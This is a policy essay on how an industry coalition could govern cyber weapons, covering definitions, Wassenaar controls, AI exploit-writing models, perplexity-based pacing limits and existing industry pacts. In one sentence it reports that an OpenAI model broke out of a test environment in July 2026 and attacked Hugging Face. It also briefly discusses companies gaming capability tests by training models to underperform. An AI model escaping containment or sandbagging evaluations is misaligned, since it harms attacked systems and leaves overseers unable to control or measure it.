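# How Large Technology Companies Could Jointly Control Software with Weapons Potential

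## Cyber weapons and the case for control by industry

A cyber weapon is software designed to harm the integrity, availability or confidentiality of someone else's computers or data, regardless of who uses it or why. Criminals use such software to steal and extort, intelligence agencies use it to spy, and armed forces use it to wreck equipment. Security staff use much the same software to test their own defenses. Governments punish some uses of it but have done little to limit who may make or own it.

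Large technology companies could try to fill that gap by forming a coalition to monitor and restrict the software together. They would have technical leverage because they run the systems that host, sign, install or execute software. A company that runs an app store, for example, can refuse to carry a program. They would also have market leverage through buying, selling, contracting, investing, hiring or suing. Such a coalition would be a form of self-governance, in which companies set and enforce rules on themselves without a legal duty to do so. The term would fit only loosely, though, because people outside the member companies write much of the software in question.

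### What a cyber weapon is

The definition above follows the Stanford cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, a 2016 chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Lin distinguishes three kinds of harm. A loss of integrity means data or programs no longer behave as their users expect. A loss of availability means people can't use a service when they need it, and a loss of confidentiality means outsiders see what the owner meant to keep secret. Stuxnet, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, caused a loss of integrity. The theft of more than 40 million card records from the retailer Target in 2013 was a loss of confidentiality. Most recorded uses of cyber weapons up to 2016 were more like the Target theft than Stuxnet.

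Lin's definition is based on effect, not purpose. A program that disables a computer's encryption has the same effect whether police with a warrant or a thief uses it. The definition is also so broad that it includes spam, because spam wastes the recipient's time and makes the mailbox less usable. Lin concedes that "weapon" is an awkward word for all this, but he knows no better one.

A cyber weapon generally has two parts, penetration and payload. The penetration part reaches the target, over the Internet or through physical access, and takes advantage of a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit. Code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. *Curbing the Market for Cyber Weapons* (Stockton and Golabek-Goldman,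 2013) points out that one zero-day can open a great many systems because many organizations run the same programs. It cites expert estimates that finding a zero-day and turning it into a weapon often took more than five hundred days.

The payload is the part of the weapon that acts once it is inside a computer. It may delete files, alter them, copy itself to other machines or wait for instructions. Sometimes a person with remote access does this work by hand. Breaking in and causing damage take different skills. Hacking gets an attacker into the computer that runs a power plant, but damaging the plant takes knowledge of power plants. In a talk published in *Managing the Benefits and Risks of Nuclear, Biological, and Information Technologies* (Rosner, Acton and colleagues, 2016), Lin said that most hackers know little about centrifuges or generators.

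This division matters to anyone who wants to police the software, because only the payload determines whether an intrusion is espionage or sabotage, and it may not be present when a defender spots the penetration part. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, may need the same exploit as a criminal. A company that finds an exploit on its servers therefore learns which systems the exploit can open, but little about who intends to use it or why.

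### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Writers on technology and security use "dual-use" in two ways. Lin borrows a definition from the life sciences, in which a dual-use technology is one intended for beneficial purposes that others can misuse for harm. The older meaning, which the United States government and the European Commission apply in their export rules, is technology with both civilian and military applications. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) uses both meanings and treats the one about benefit and harm as more general.

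The wider of the two meanings is more useful here, so dual-use software is software that serves a beneficial purpose and can also be misused for harm. A coalition would plainly care about a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays, even if the program had no military application. Still, the label is less helpful for judging software than for judging germs. Nearly everyone agrees that whoever uses a biological weapon is in the wrong, whereas each nation regards its own cyber espionage as beneficial and its rivals' as harmful. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* likewise reports experts' view that the term works differently for cyber tools than in traditional arms control, and that the law might treat parts of the same weapon differently.

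Lin denies that information technology as a whole is dual-use. He compares it to physics and biology, which people also use for many purposes, only some of them worrying. Criminals use pencils and telephones, which are information technology in the broad sense, but nobody proposes to regulate pencils. He adds that programming is a medium for expressing thought, and that it is hard to imagine governing such a medium in a meaningful way. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, ask how to prevent the misuse of information technology generally, and they see the dual-use problem across many of its applications. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since both approaches end up examining particular applications. A coalition would have to do the same, because a rule against "dangerous programming" would apply to everyone who programs.

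### Why controls are so weak

Lin gives four reasons why so few controls on cyber weapons exist. First, the technology is everywhere. Second, except at the high end, making a weapon requires a computer but no special laboratory. Lin says he made such weapons himself as a teenager. Third, the work is engineering, so a government cannot slow it by withholding research grants. Fourth, governments find the weapons too useful to give up, especially for espionage, because they are cheap, easy to deny, and adjustable to almost any level of effect.

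His third reason is that using cyber weapons crosses no clear threshold. Everyone would notice even a small nuclear explosion, but people use cyber weapons every day and many uses are pranks or go unnoticed, so it is hard to build a taboo against using them at all. Finally, people can gain the expertise in many ways. They can learn hacking from free tutorials without a degree, and universities that had long avoided teaching it had begun to offer courses by 2016. Lin called the outlook "grim".

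He was discussing governance of every kind and did not propose a coalition of companies. His four reasons do not count equally against such a coalition. Governments' demand for the weapons blocks treaties, but a company that makes office software has no spy agency that wants to use them, and it feels that demand only as pressure from customers and regulators. The lack of a threshold makes it hard for states to agree on which uses deserve a response, but a company can drop a program from its service without deciding whether the program amounts to an act of war. The spread of computers and know-how undermines a company's controls as much as a government's, because someone whom one supplier refuses can build the software alone or get it elsewhere.

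Elisa Harris compares information technology with nuclear and biological technology in *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of the same 2016 volume. She ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, followed by biological technology and then information technology. The table summarizes part of her comparison.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
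| What a weapon takes | Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, costly and difficult to make | A pathogen or toxin, increasingly easy to modify but hard to weaponize and spread | No special materials; high-end weapons remain challenging |
| Where the technology is | Fewer than ten countries supply reactors and the equipment to make weapons material | Government, academic and private laboratories in many countries | Wherever there are computers |
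| Industry commitment to screen orders | Yes, by exporters of nuclear power plants | Yes, by synthetic biology associations | No |
| National guidelines for such screening | No | Yes, in the United States | No |

The row on industry commitments is the most relevant to a coalition. Companies in two dangerous trades had agreed to check who was ordering from them and what the order was for, although no treaty required it. Private companies can therefore screen dual-use goods, but this works because customers have to place an order. A laboratory that wants a stretch of synthetic DNA commonly sends the sequence to a supplier, which can examine it. In 2016 someone writing a cyber weapon did not have to place a comparable order.

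Harris also suggests that the gap existed because cyberattacks had not yet killed anyone. In her account, governments give up a technology only when the stakes are high, which in the past has meant human lives. She found the information technology industry itself reluctant to go beyond export controls and codes of conduct.

### The argument for a coalition

The idea has no obvious originator. Researchers studied when private firms will hold one another to strict standards on dangerous goods before the question was applied to software. In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, Engelhardt and Maurer (2012) built an economic model of when large "downstream" firms, which buy a dual-use product, can force strict rules on the "upstream" firms that sell it. They used genetically engineered viruses as an example of the danger and found that industry rules approach the best possible rules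 where the buyers have strong market power. In *Self-Governance in Science*, Maurer (2017) examined the history of private rules on matters from labor conditions to biological weapons, looking for the market conditions that make such rules last.

For software companies, the closest early statement is a Microsoft paper from June 2016. *From Articulation to Implementation* (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016) proposed norms for the industry to match the ones Microsoft had already proposed for states. Under these norms, global technology companies should not trade in vulnerabilities for offensive purposes, and they should work together to defend against attacks by states. A coalition to control software with weapons potential would go much further, because it would restrict software that other people write.

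Laid out in steps, the argument for it has five premises:

1. The companies can identify the dangerous software well enough to write a workable rule about it.
2. They can see the software when people make it, trade it or use it.
3. They can restrict it, by technical or market leverage.
4. They will act together, and go on doing so when it costs them business.
5. Outsiders cannot easily replace what the companies withhold.

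If all five are true, fewer people will be able to use the software, but the world may not be safer, because the people who lose access may include defenders. Lin suggests that the most important beneficial purpose of cyber weapons is to let defenders test themselves. A coalition that took exploits away from both testers and criminals could make computers easier to attack. The argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption that restriction hinders attackers more than defenders.

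The premises can also be only partly true, and the shortfalls compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coalition's rule covers 80 percent of harmful uses, its members see half of those, they block 80 percent of what they see, and half of the people they block find no substitute. The coalition then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 16 percent, of harmful uses. That might still be very valuable, but it is far from control, and the figure falls close to zero if any one of the four rates does.

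Cyber weapons are hard to identify because the purpose of software, unlike its effects, is not a technical fact. Charney and colleagues complained that export controls on intrusion software also covered the penetration testing tools that defenders rely on.

Large companies can detect the use of cyber weapons more easily than their development. They observe attacks through telemetry, the reports that their products send back about how they are running, and Charney and colleagues note that these companies are often the first to respond. Someone who writes a weapon on a private machine may leave nothing for the companies to detect until the weapon is used.

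The makers of popular products can restrict cyber weapons in a way nobody else can, by repairing a flaw for all their customers. Exploits of that flaw then stop working on every machine that installs the repair. The companies' market leverage is less certain. The result in *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* depends on large buyers whose business the sellers need. Technology companies are buyers when they pay bounties for reports of flaws in their own products, but a seller of zero-days who offends them can still sell to governments and criminals.

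There is some evidence that companies will act together. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Cyber mercenaries* describes an industry group's principles, which commit companies to countering the market for offensive software and services. But principles are easier to adopt than to enforce, and the industry's interests diverge. Charney and colleagues exempt firms that work for a single government from their norms, though these firms may help build its cyber weapons. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) finds that AI companies had trouble even sharing the results of tests on their models, largely because they feared leaks of intellectual property and could not tell whether antitrust law allowed it.

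Engelhardt and Maurer's model gives little reason to expect that fear of the government would hold such a group together. In the model, the prospect of a regulatory backlash after a disaster is never an adequate substitute for full legal liability, and it even makes things worse. Stockton and Golabek-Goldman describe substantial legal uncertainty over any attempt to hold software companies liable for damage from exploits of their products.

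In 2016, the premise about replacement looked like the weakest one. Charney and colleagues conceded that governments would keep seeking vulnerabilities for offense and that some vendors would always supply them. Skeptics had long argued that rules would only push the trade underground. Stockton and Golabek-Goldman did not think this justified inaction, but they proposed export controls, prosecutions and incentives for safer software, all of which require a government.

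### Choke points, in 2016 and now

Lin attributes much of the difficulty of controlling cyber weapons to a lack of "choke points", steps that everyone who wants a weapon has to go through. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can watch for both. Cyber weapons have no such ingredient, and Harris therefore concludes that governing their development is nearly impossible. A coalition could not realistically stop people from writing the weapons, so it would have to intervene later, when a weapon spreads, reaches a flaw it can exploit, or runs.

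*Cyber Disarmament* (2026) considers the flaw the most promising of these places. It treats cyber capabilities as assemblages of technical and human components, and vulnerabilities as the component that often makes the rest usable. It therefore sees a good system for reporting and repairing flaws as the practical form of disarmament. Such a system would shorten the time for which an exploit works, though it would not abolish anyone's capabilities. The proposal suits large technology companies, since the flaws are often in their products. It is also consistent with Lin's observation that a given weapon can often be used only once, because using it tends to reveal the vulnerability. However, a company cannot repair a zero-day it has not heard of, and some attacks need no defect in the product, such as those that flood a service with traffic or exploit a setting that its owner got wrong.

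Another possible point of control is the computer on which the weapon would run. Lin thinks it fairly straightforward to block unwanted content at the receiving end if the content can be clearly specified and the recipient wants it blocked. Blocking it in transit would require rebuilding the Internet, which was designed to carry data without regard to meaning. Operating system suppliers are already at the receiving end, but they can shield only their own customers. The attacker still has the weapon and can look for a target that runs a different operating system.

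The largest change since Lin wrote is that a few companies now make AI models that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. Building the strongest models takes more money and computing power than most organizations have. When such a model runs on its maker's servers, every request goes through the maker, who can inspect it, refuse it or close the account. The maker can also use staged access, giving a capable model to selected users, usually defenders, before or instead of the public. The maker's position is much closer to a DNA supplier's than anything available in 2016, because the maker can screen requests as the supplier screens orders.

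It is less clear whether this rescues the argument. The new models do not change two of Lin's four reasons. Governments want the weapons as much as ever, and there is still no threshold. The effect on expertise is mixed. More people can obtain skill that once took years to acquire, possibly including the knowledge of generators and centrifuges that most hackers lacked, but those who rely on a hosted model obtain it from a supplier who can refuse them. Refusing the right people raises the old problem of identification, since a request to find the flaws in a program can read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief.

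Skilled people can also still write exploits without a model's help, and a supplier can't refuse access to an open-weight model once its parameters are available for anyone to download and run. The value of the new choke point therefore depends on how far the best hosted models stay ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the lead is six months, a coalition that withheld its models from attackers and gave them to defenders would gain about six months to find and repair the flaws that the next open-weight model will expose.

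## Deciding which software to cover

A supplier that is able to refuse requests still needs a rule for which ones to refuse. A coalition could base the rule on what the software is designed to do, the damage it can cause, who sells or uses it, or how it scores on a test of capability. Five cases show how far these approaches differ:

- a commercial penetration-testing kit, which a security firm sells to professional testers
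- a demonstration exploit, which a researcher publishes after the product's maker has released a fix
- an automatic bug-finding tool, such as a fuzzer, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it crashes
- a new method of breaking encryption
- a general AI coding model, which can write exploits because it can write most kinds of code

Proposals to slow AI development face a similar drafting problem. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wanted to limit the computing power that AI companies spend on making their models more capable, so they had to say which work counts. They asked for a definition that still works when companies relabel what they do, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They also preferred covering too much to covering too little. A coalition could adopt the first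 two criteria unchanged, but it should be warier of covering too much, because defenders would lose tools too.

### What the software is designed to do

Governments have already tried to define cyber weapons by their design through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. It replaced the Cold War system Western states used to keep technology from the Soviet bloc, and had 41 member countries in 2017. The members agree on a common list of goods, but each country writes and enforces its own export rules, and none can veto another's sales. China, Israel and Brazil were not members in 2019.

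In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the list. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) traces the addition to a series of cases in which oppressive governments used surveillance technology, and to pressure from human rights groups.

Software must meet both parts of the definition. First, someone must have "specially designed or modified" it, either to "avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'" or to "defeat 'protective countermeasures'" on a computer or networked device. Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Countermeasures include sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't reach the rest of the machine. Second, the software must either extract or alter data, or modify the "standard execution path of a program" so that the program runs instructions from outside.

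Defenders do these things too. For example, a tester checking whether a bank's antivirus product would detect an intruder needs software that can evade it. Ruohonen and Kimppa argue that the second part is broad enough to cover vulnerability scanners, fuzzers and perhaps the forensic tools that investigators use after a break-in. That may overstate the problem, since a fuzzer doesn't normally hide from anything and a strict reading of the first part would exclude it. The drafters also exempted debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and copy-protection software, and the list as a whole excludes software in the public domain. But a company that could be penalized for misjudging whether its software is covered would still have reason to apply for a licence.

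The definition also missed the many attacks that don't make a program run instructions from outside. An attacker may instead exploit a flaw in a website or a logic error, where the program runs as written but the code is wrong. Ruohonen and Kimppa think the flaws that do fit the definition have probably become less common, partly because newer programming languages prevent many of them.

The addition drew little notice until May 2015, when the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to implement it. The controls applied to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software. The department said these included "network penetration testing products that use intrusion software to identify vulnerabilities". It also counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as technology for developing such software. On that reading,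 a security firm might have needed a licence to send an unpublished exploit to a colleague abroad.

A Google spokesperson called the rules dangerously broad and vague, and warned of the cost to companies that run campaigns to find flaws in their own products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the rules would affect security research. By July the security companies Synack and FireEye had joined a coalition against the proposal, and the department withdrew it that month. Ruohonen and Kimppa leave open whether the opposition caused the withdrawal, because the department may have published a hurried draft mainly to collect comments.

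The United States then turned against the 2013 wording itself. Its negotiators wanted to delete the concept of intrusion software altogether, but they failed. Ruohonen and Kimppa place the renegotiation at the members' meeting in December 2016, but that meeting can't have settled the matter, because in April 2017 BSA (2017), a software trade association, was still asking for a narrower definition. It warned that network defenders would need licences for even basic repairs. BSA issued the statement jointly with the Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity, whose members included Microsoft, Intel, Symantec and the defense contractor Raytheon. The 2018 list exempts vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents, so the members must have agreed to those exemptions after BSA's statement.

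Even with the exemptions, an exploit's status depends partly on what people do with it, although the amended control still defines software by its design. A researcher who sends an exploit to the product's maker is disclosing a vulnerability, but would have a harder time saying so after selling the same file to a broker. The episode is also relevant to who would join a coalition, because Microsoft and Intel, two obvious candidates, both belonged to a group that had fought a design-based rule.

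### The damage it can cause

Lin defines a cyber weapon by its effect. A coalition could do the same by covering any software that could cause serious harm, so it wouldn't have to argue about what the designer intended. The rule would also cover a new method of breaking encryption, which could expose the secrets of millions of people without evading any antivirus software.

The damage software can do depends largely on things outside it. Depending on the payload, an exploit for a popular program might let a tester read a harmless file or let a criminal lock up a hospital's records. Whoever applied the rule would have to assume a payload and a target, and if they assumed the worst, nearly every exploit would qualify. An AI coding model would also qualify, as would a fuzzer if the rule counted the harm from the flaws it finds.

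The potential damage also changes over time. When a researcher publishes a demonstration exploit, it threatens every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. If half of the unpatched machines received the fix each month, one in eight would still be vulnerable after three months. A rule based on potential damage might therefore restrict the exploit on the day it came out and allow it a few months later. But defenders want the exploit most on the first day, to check whether their fixes have worked.

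Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary tools but miss small-scale abuse. Spyware on one dissident's phone destroys no equipment and may cause almost no financial loss. A rule that counted only large losses would not cover it, even though this kind of surveillance prompted the Wassenaar controls.

### Who sells it and who uses it

BSA described the real aim of those controls as barring "specific companies from exporting specific tools to specific end-users for specific purposes". Such a rule would restrict transactions instead of software, so a seller could supply a testing kit to a bank's security team but would have to refuse it to an extortion gang. Technology companies already accept part of this approach, since their 2023 principles on cyber mercenaries target firms that sell intrusion tools and services.

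This approach handles the commercial kit better than the others because there is an order to examine, as there is when a laboratory buys synthetic DNA. It fails when nobody places an order. Anyone can copy a published exploit, and many fuzzers are free. A mathematician who discovers a way to break encryption may never sell it. Even commercial software can be obtained without an order, as when criminals used pirated copies of the testing kit Cobalt Strike.

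The rule would also exclude some legitimate users. A student, or a freelance researcher in a country where the seller has no office, may be unable to prove their intentions. If the coalition blacklisted a seller for supplying a repressive government, that seller's honest customers would lose their tools too.

Governments are a difficult case because their police forces and spy agencies break into computers without the owner's permission. A coalition could establish as a fact whether a buyer is a government, but judging whether that government is acceptable would mean taking a political position, and members in different countries would be unlikely to agree.

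### A measured level of capability

A capability threshold is attractive because it is a number. The Wassenaar members tried one in 1998, when they brought "strong" encryption, as measured by key length, under control. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a longer key is harder to find by trying them all. Products with shorter keys stayed outside the controls, at the request of the United States and its technology industry. The rule was simple to apply but didn't last. Evidence was mounting that many weak ciphers were insecure, so the freely exportable products gave poor protection. In 2000 the European Union abolished its controls on encryption exports between its members, and the United States relaxed its controls for those countries and several others.

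In late 2026 leading AI companies began to argue about a threshold for their models to keep AI in general under human control. Nobody was proposing a test for cyber weapons, but the argument is relevant here because these companies could well belong to a coalition and were trying to agree on a number they could all measure.

The number was perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or small piece of text, across a huge collection of writing. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the test text has N tokens, then

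loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a minimum.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the company's own scores and proposed comparing developers by perplexity. He wanted them to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative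 to people. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

There is a fair case for the measure. Lorica (2026) grants in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that better scores have come with advances in mathematics, reasoning and cybersecurity. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR called the measure a natural metric to set limits around.

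Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's figures, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes the drawbacks and includes his numbers.

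Kaplan's main complaint was that perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, scoring 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Kaplan also thought a developer could evade the limit with almost no effort by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. And a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models stop doing what people intend. He proposed also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

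Other evidence supports him on the first point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved enormously. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might have stopped very little in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when perplexity stays the same, capability in open-weight reasoning models grows about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

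The scores are also hard to compare between companies because each company's software divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If one company splits the passage into 50 tokens and the other into 100, the first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second 2, although they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if everyone used the same test text.

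Deliberate gaming would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. They expect auditors to notice such a crude trick, but detecting subtler ones might require people to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They still favor the proposal because they think an imperfect standard could be amended.

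Perplexity seems the wrong measure for a coalition concerned with cyber weapons, even if nobody games it. It leaves out much of the training most likely to make a model good at exploits, because models practise writing code during reinforcement learning. It also doesn't measure what a model can do to a particular computer. Testers could measure this directly by giving the finished model unfamiliar programs on isolated machines and counting the flaws it finds and exploits. They could test a fuzzer or a penetration-testing kit the same way, which they can't do with perplexity. The score would show only how powerful a tool is. Companies could also game this test by training a model to do badly on it, and testers would have to keep making it harder as models improved.

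### The five cases compared

The table is based on a design rule that follows the Wassenaar wording and a capability rule that directly tests whether software can find and exploit flaws.

| | Design | Damage | Seller or user | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial penetration-testing kit | Covered, even for honest testers | Covered, since criminals could do serious harm with it | Covered only for unacceptable customers; misses stolen copies | Depends on the test: strong against neglected machines, weak against updated ones |
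| Demonstration exploit published after a fix | Covered if it evades a defense, though publication may exempt it | Covered until most machines have the fix | Missed, since anyone can copy it | Missed, since it opens only one flaw |
| Automatic bug-finding tool | Unclear; a strict reading leaves it out | Covered only if the flaws it finds count as its damage | Covered only for unacceptable customers; misses free tools | Covered if it finds enough serious flaws, however useful it is to defenders |
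| New method of breaking encryption | Missed, since it need not evade any defense on a device | Covered | Missed unless the discoverer supplies it to someone | Missed, unless the test includes code-breaking |
| General AI coding model | Missed, since its makers designed it to write code of all kinds | Covered, along with much other general software | Covered account by account if hosted; missed if open-weight | Covered above the threshold |

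The damage rule comes closest to covering all five cases, but only because it also covers so much other software. The design rule is too narrow to cover the newest case, the AI model, which may be more useful to an attacker than any kit. Only the seller-or-user rule separates the honest tester from the criminal who wants the same product, and only when someone knows who the user is.

Tools and methods for breaking encryption are hard to fit into almost any definition of covered software. The Wassenaar list has a separate heading for products that defeat or weaken information security, so a finished code-breaking product might need a licence even though it isn't intrusion software. But a method for breaking encryption can be a few pages of mathematics. Companies that find mathematical weaknesses in encryption, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, have to decide whom to tell before there is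 any software to restrict.

### The most workable rule

A coalition would probably do best with a two-step rule. First, it would publish a list of products designed to break into computers or control them covertly, and products that scored above a set level on a direct test of finding and exploiting flaws. Second, members would supply a listed product only to customers whose identity they had checked and who could show that the owners of the target systems had consented.

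A supplier can check a tester's permission more easily than the tester's purpose, because a tester normally has a contract that names the client and the systems. The rule would also need the exemptions that the Wassenaar members added late, for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, because both are too urgent to wait for paperwork. Exploits published after a fix should also be exempt, since anyone can copy them and defenders use them to check that the fix works.

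Under this rule, the commercial kit stays on sale to testers with a contract, and the demonstration exploit stays public. Most bug-finding tools stay off the list. An AI coding model goes on the list if it scores high enough in testing, but the member could still let everyone use it for ordinary programming and limit help with exploits to customers it has checked. The coalition would have to handle each new method of breaking encryption separately.

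The rule would still produce many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a listed product and 20 of them are attackers. If the check turns away 90 percent of the attackers and 5 percent of everyone else, it refuses 18 attackers and 49 honest applicants, and two attackers get the product. A stricter check might stop those two but would probably turn away more honest applicants, especially those without an employer to vouch for them.

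A rule that requires the owner's permission would also miss some attackers. Researchers often study a popular program by attacking a copy on their own computer, which needs nobody else's consent. An attacker can prepare an exploit the same way, and the supplier would see no difference until the attacker used it on someone else. Police and intelligence agencies could rarely show the owner's permission, so the coalition would have to refuse them all or write an exception, which would bring back the argument over which governments are acceptable.

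## Forming the coalition within competition law

A rule about dangerous software works only if enough companies apply it, but competition law limits what rivals may promise each other. A promise to exclude another company's product is among the most legally risky they can make. Since 2018, technology companies have formed or joined several groups on security and AI, and the terms of those groups show how much the companies have been willing to promise.

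### What existing groups require

Thirty-four companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and Facebook, founded the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in April 2018. The accord's *New industry principles to curb cyber mercenaries* sums up the founding commitments as "strong defense, no offense, capacity building, and collective action". "No offense" means members will not help governments attack innocent people and businesses.

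That 2023 announcement introduced the principles on cyber mercenaries. The group estimated that the worldwide market for their services was worth more than $12 billion and said the customers were usually governments. Its definition covers companies whose tools let clients get into other people's devices "in ways that violate human rights and undermine democratic principles". A seller with respectable customers could therefore deny that it is a cyber mercenary.

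Forty companies endorsed the principles, including Apple and Google, which were not founders of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promise to look for misuse of their own products, detect mercenaries' activity, warn targeted customers, and share what they learn. They also promise to send cease-and-desist letters or take other lawful action, "as appropriate". The accord lets each company apply the principles under its own policies and names nobody to check on the companies.

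The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable AI models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* had found a year earlier that AI companies struggled to share even test results.

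Four more initiatives followed in the second half of 2026. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. About 40 American companies then formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. According to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Eng Woch nom "autonome Cyberugrëff"* (2026), the companies plan to develop security standards and open-source tools, such as test environments and programs that trace what an AI system has done. They made no legally binding commitments and warned against overly strict government regulation.

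On August 27, more than 100 companies signed an open letter on cyber defense, warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months and put hospitals and water plants at risk. Coker (2026) reports in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* that the letter asked security firms to build AI into their products, governments to pay for better defenses, and AI companies to provide "responsible model access", especially to operators of critical infrastructure. The signatories mainly wanted to get powerful tools to defenders, and they addressed keeping those tools from attackers only through the word "responsible".

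The most specific duties came from a meeting with the US president on September 29. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball, each company is to monitor what its models can do, empower staff to stop the models from hacking into systems, let outsiders evaluate its work, and have an independent board-level committee review the controls.

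The White House announced no means of enforcing this, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". In December it added deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by December 31, and internal controls and review committees by January 31, 2027. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines.

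LaCasse also describes the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, which began with a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes conferences, drafted the ten principles, which cover matters such as safety, honesty, human control and the environment. It is unclear whether the principles bind the signatories.

The table does not list absentees for the alliance, the letter or the Dumfries House Principles because news reports name only their best-known participants.

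| Group | Members | Notable absentees | Duties | Monitoring | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2018) | 34 founders, later more than 150 companies | Amazon, Apple and Google at the founding | Protect customers; do not help governments attack innocent people and businesses | No outside monitor | None |
| Principles on cyber mercenaries (2023) | 40, including Apple, Cisco, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Amazon, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI | Detect mercenaries, warn their targets, share information, take lawful action "as appropriate" | None | None |
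| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as of 2025 | Apple, Nvidia, xAI | Work on safety practices; share information about threats and flaws | None announced | None announced |
| Open Secure AI Alliance (July 2026) | About 40, including Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir | – | Help develop security standards and tools | None reported | None; no binding duties |
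| Open letter on cyber defense (August 2026) | More than 100, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | – | None, only recommendations | None | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Amazon, Apple, Microsoft | Control own models, admit outside evaluators, set up a review committee | Outside evaluators and the committee | None announced |
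| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | – | Build safe, honest and transparent AI under human control | None reported | None reported |

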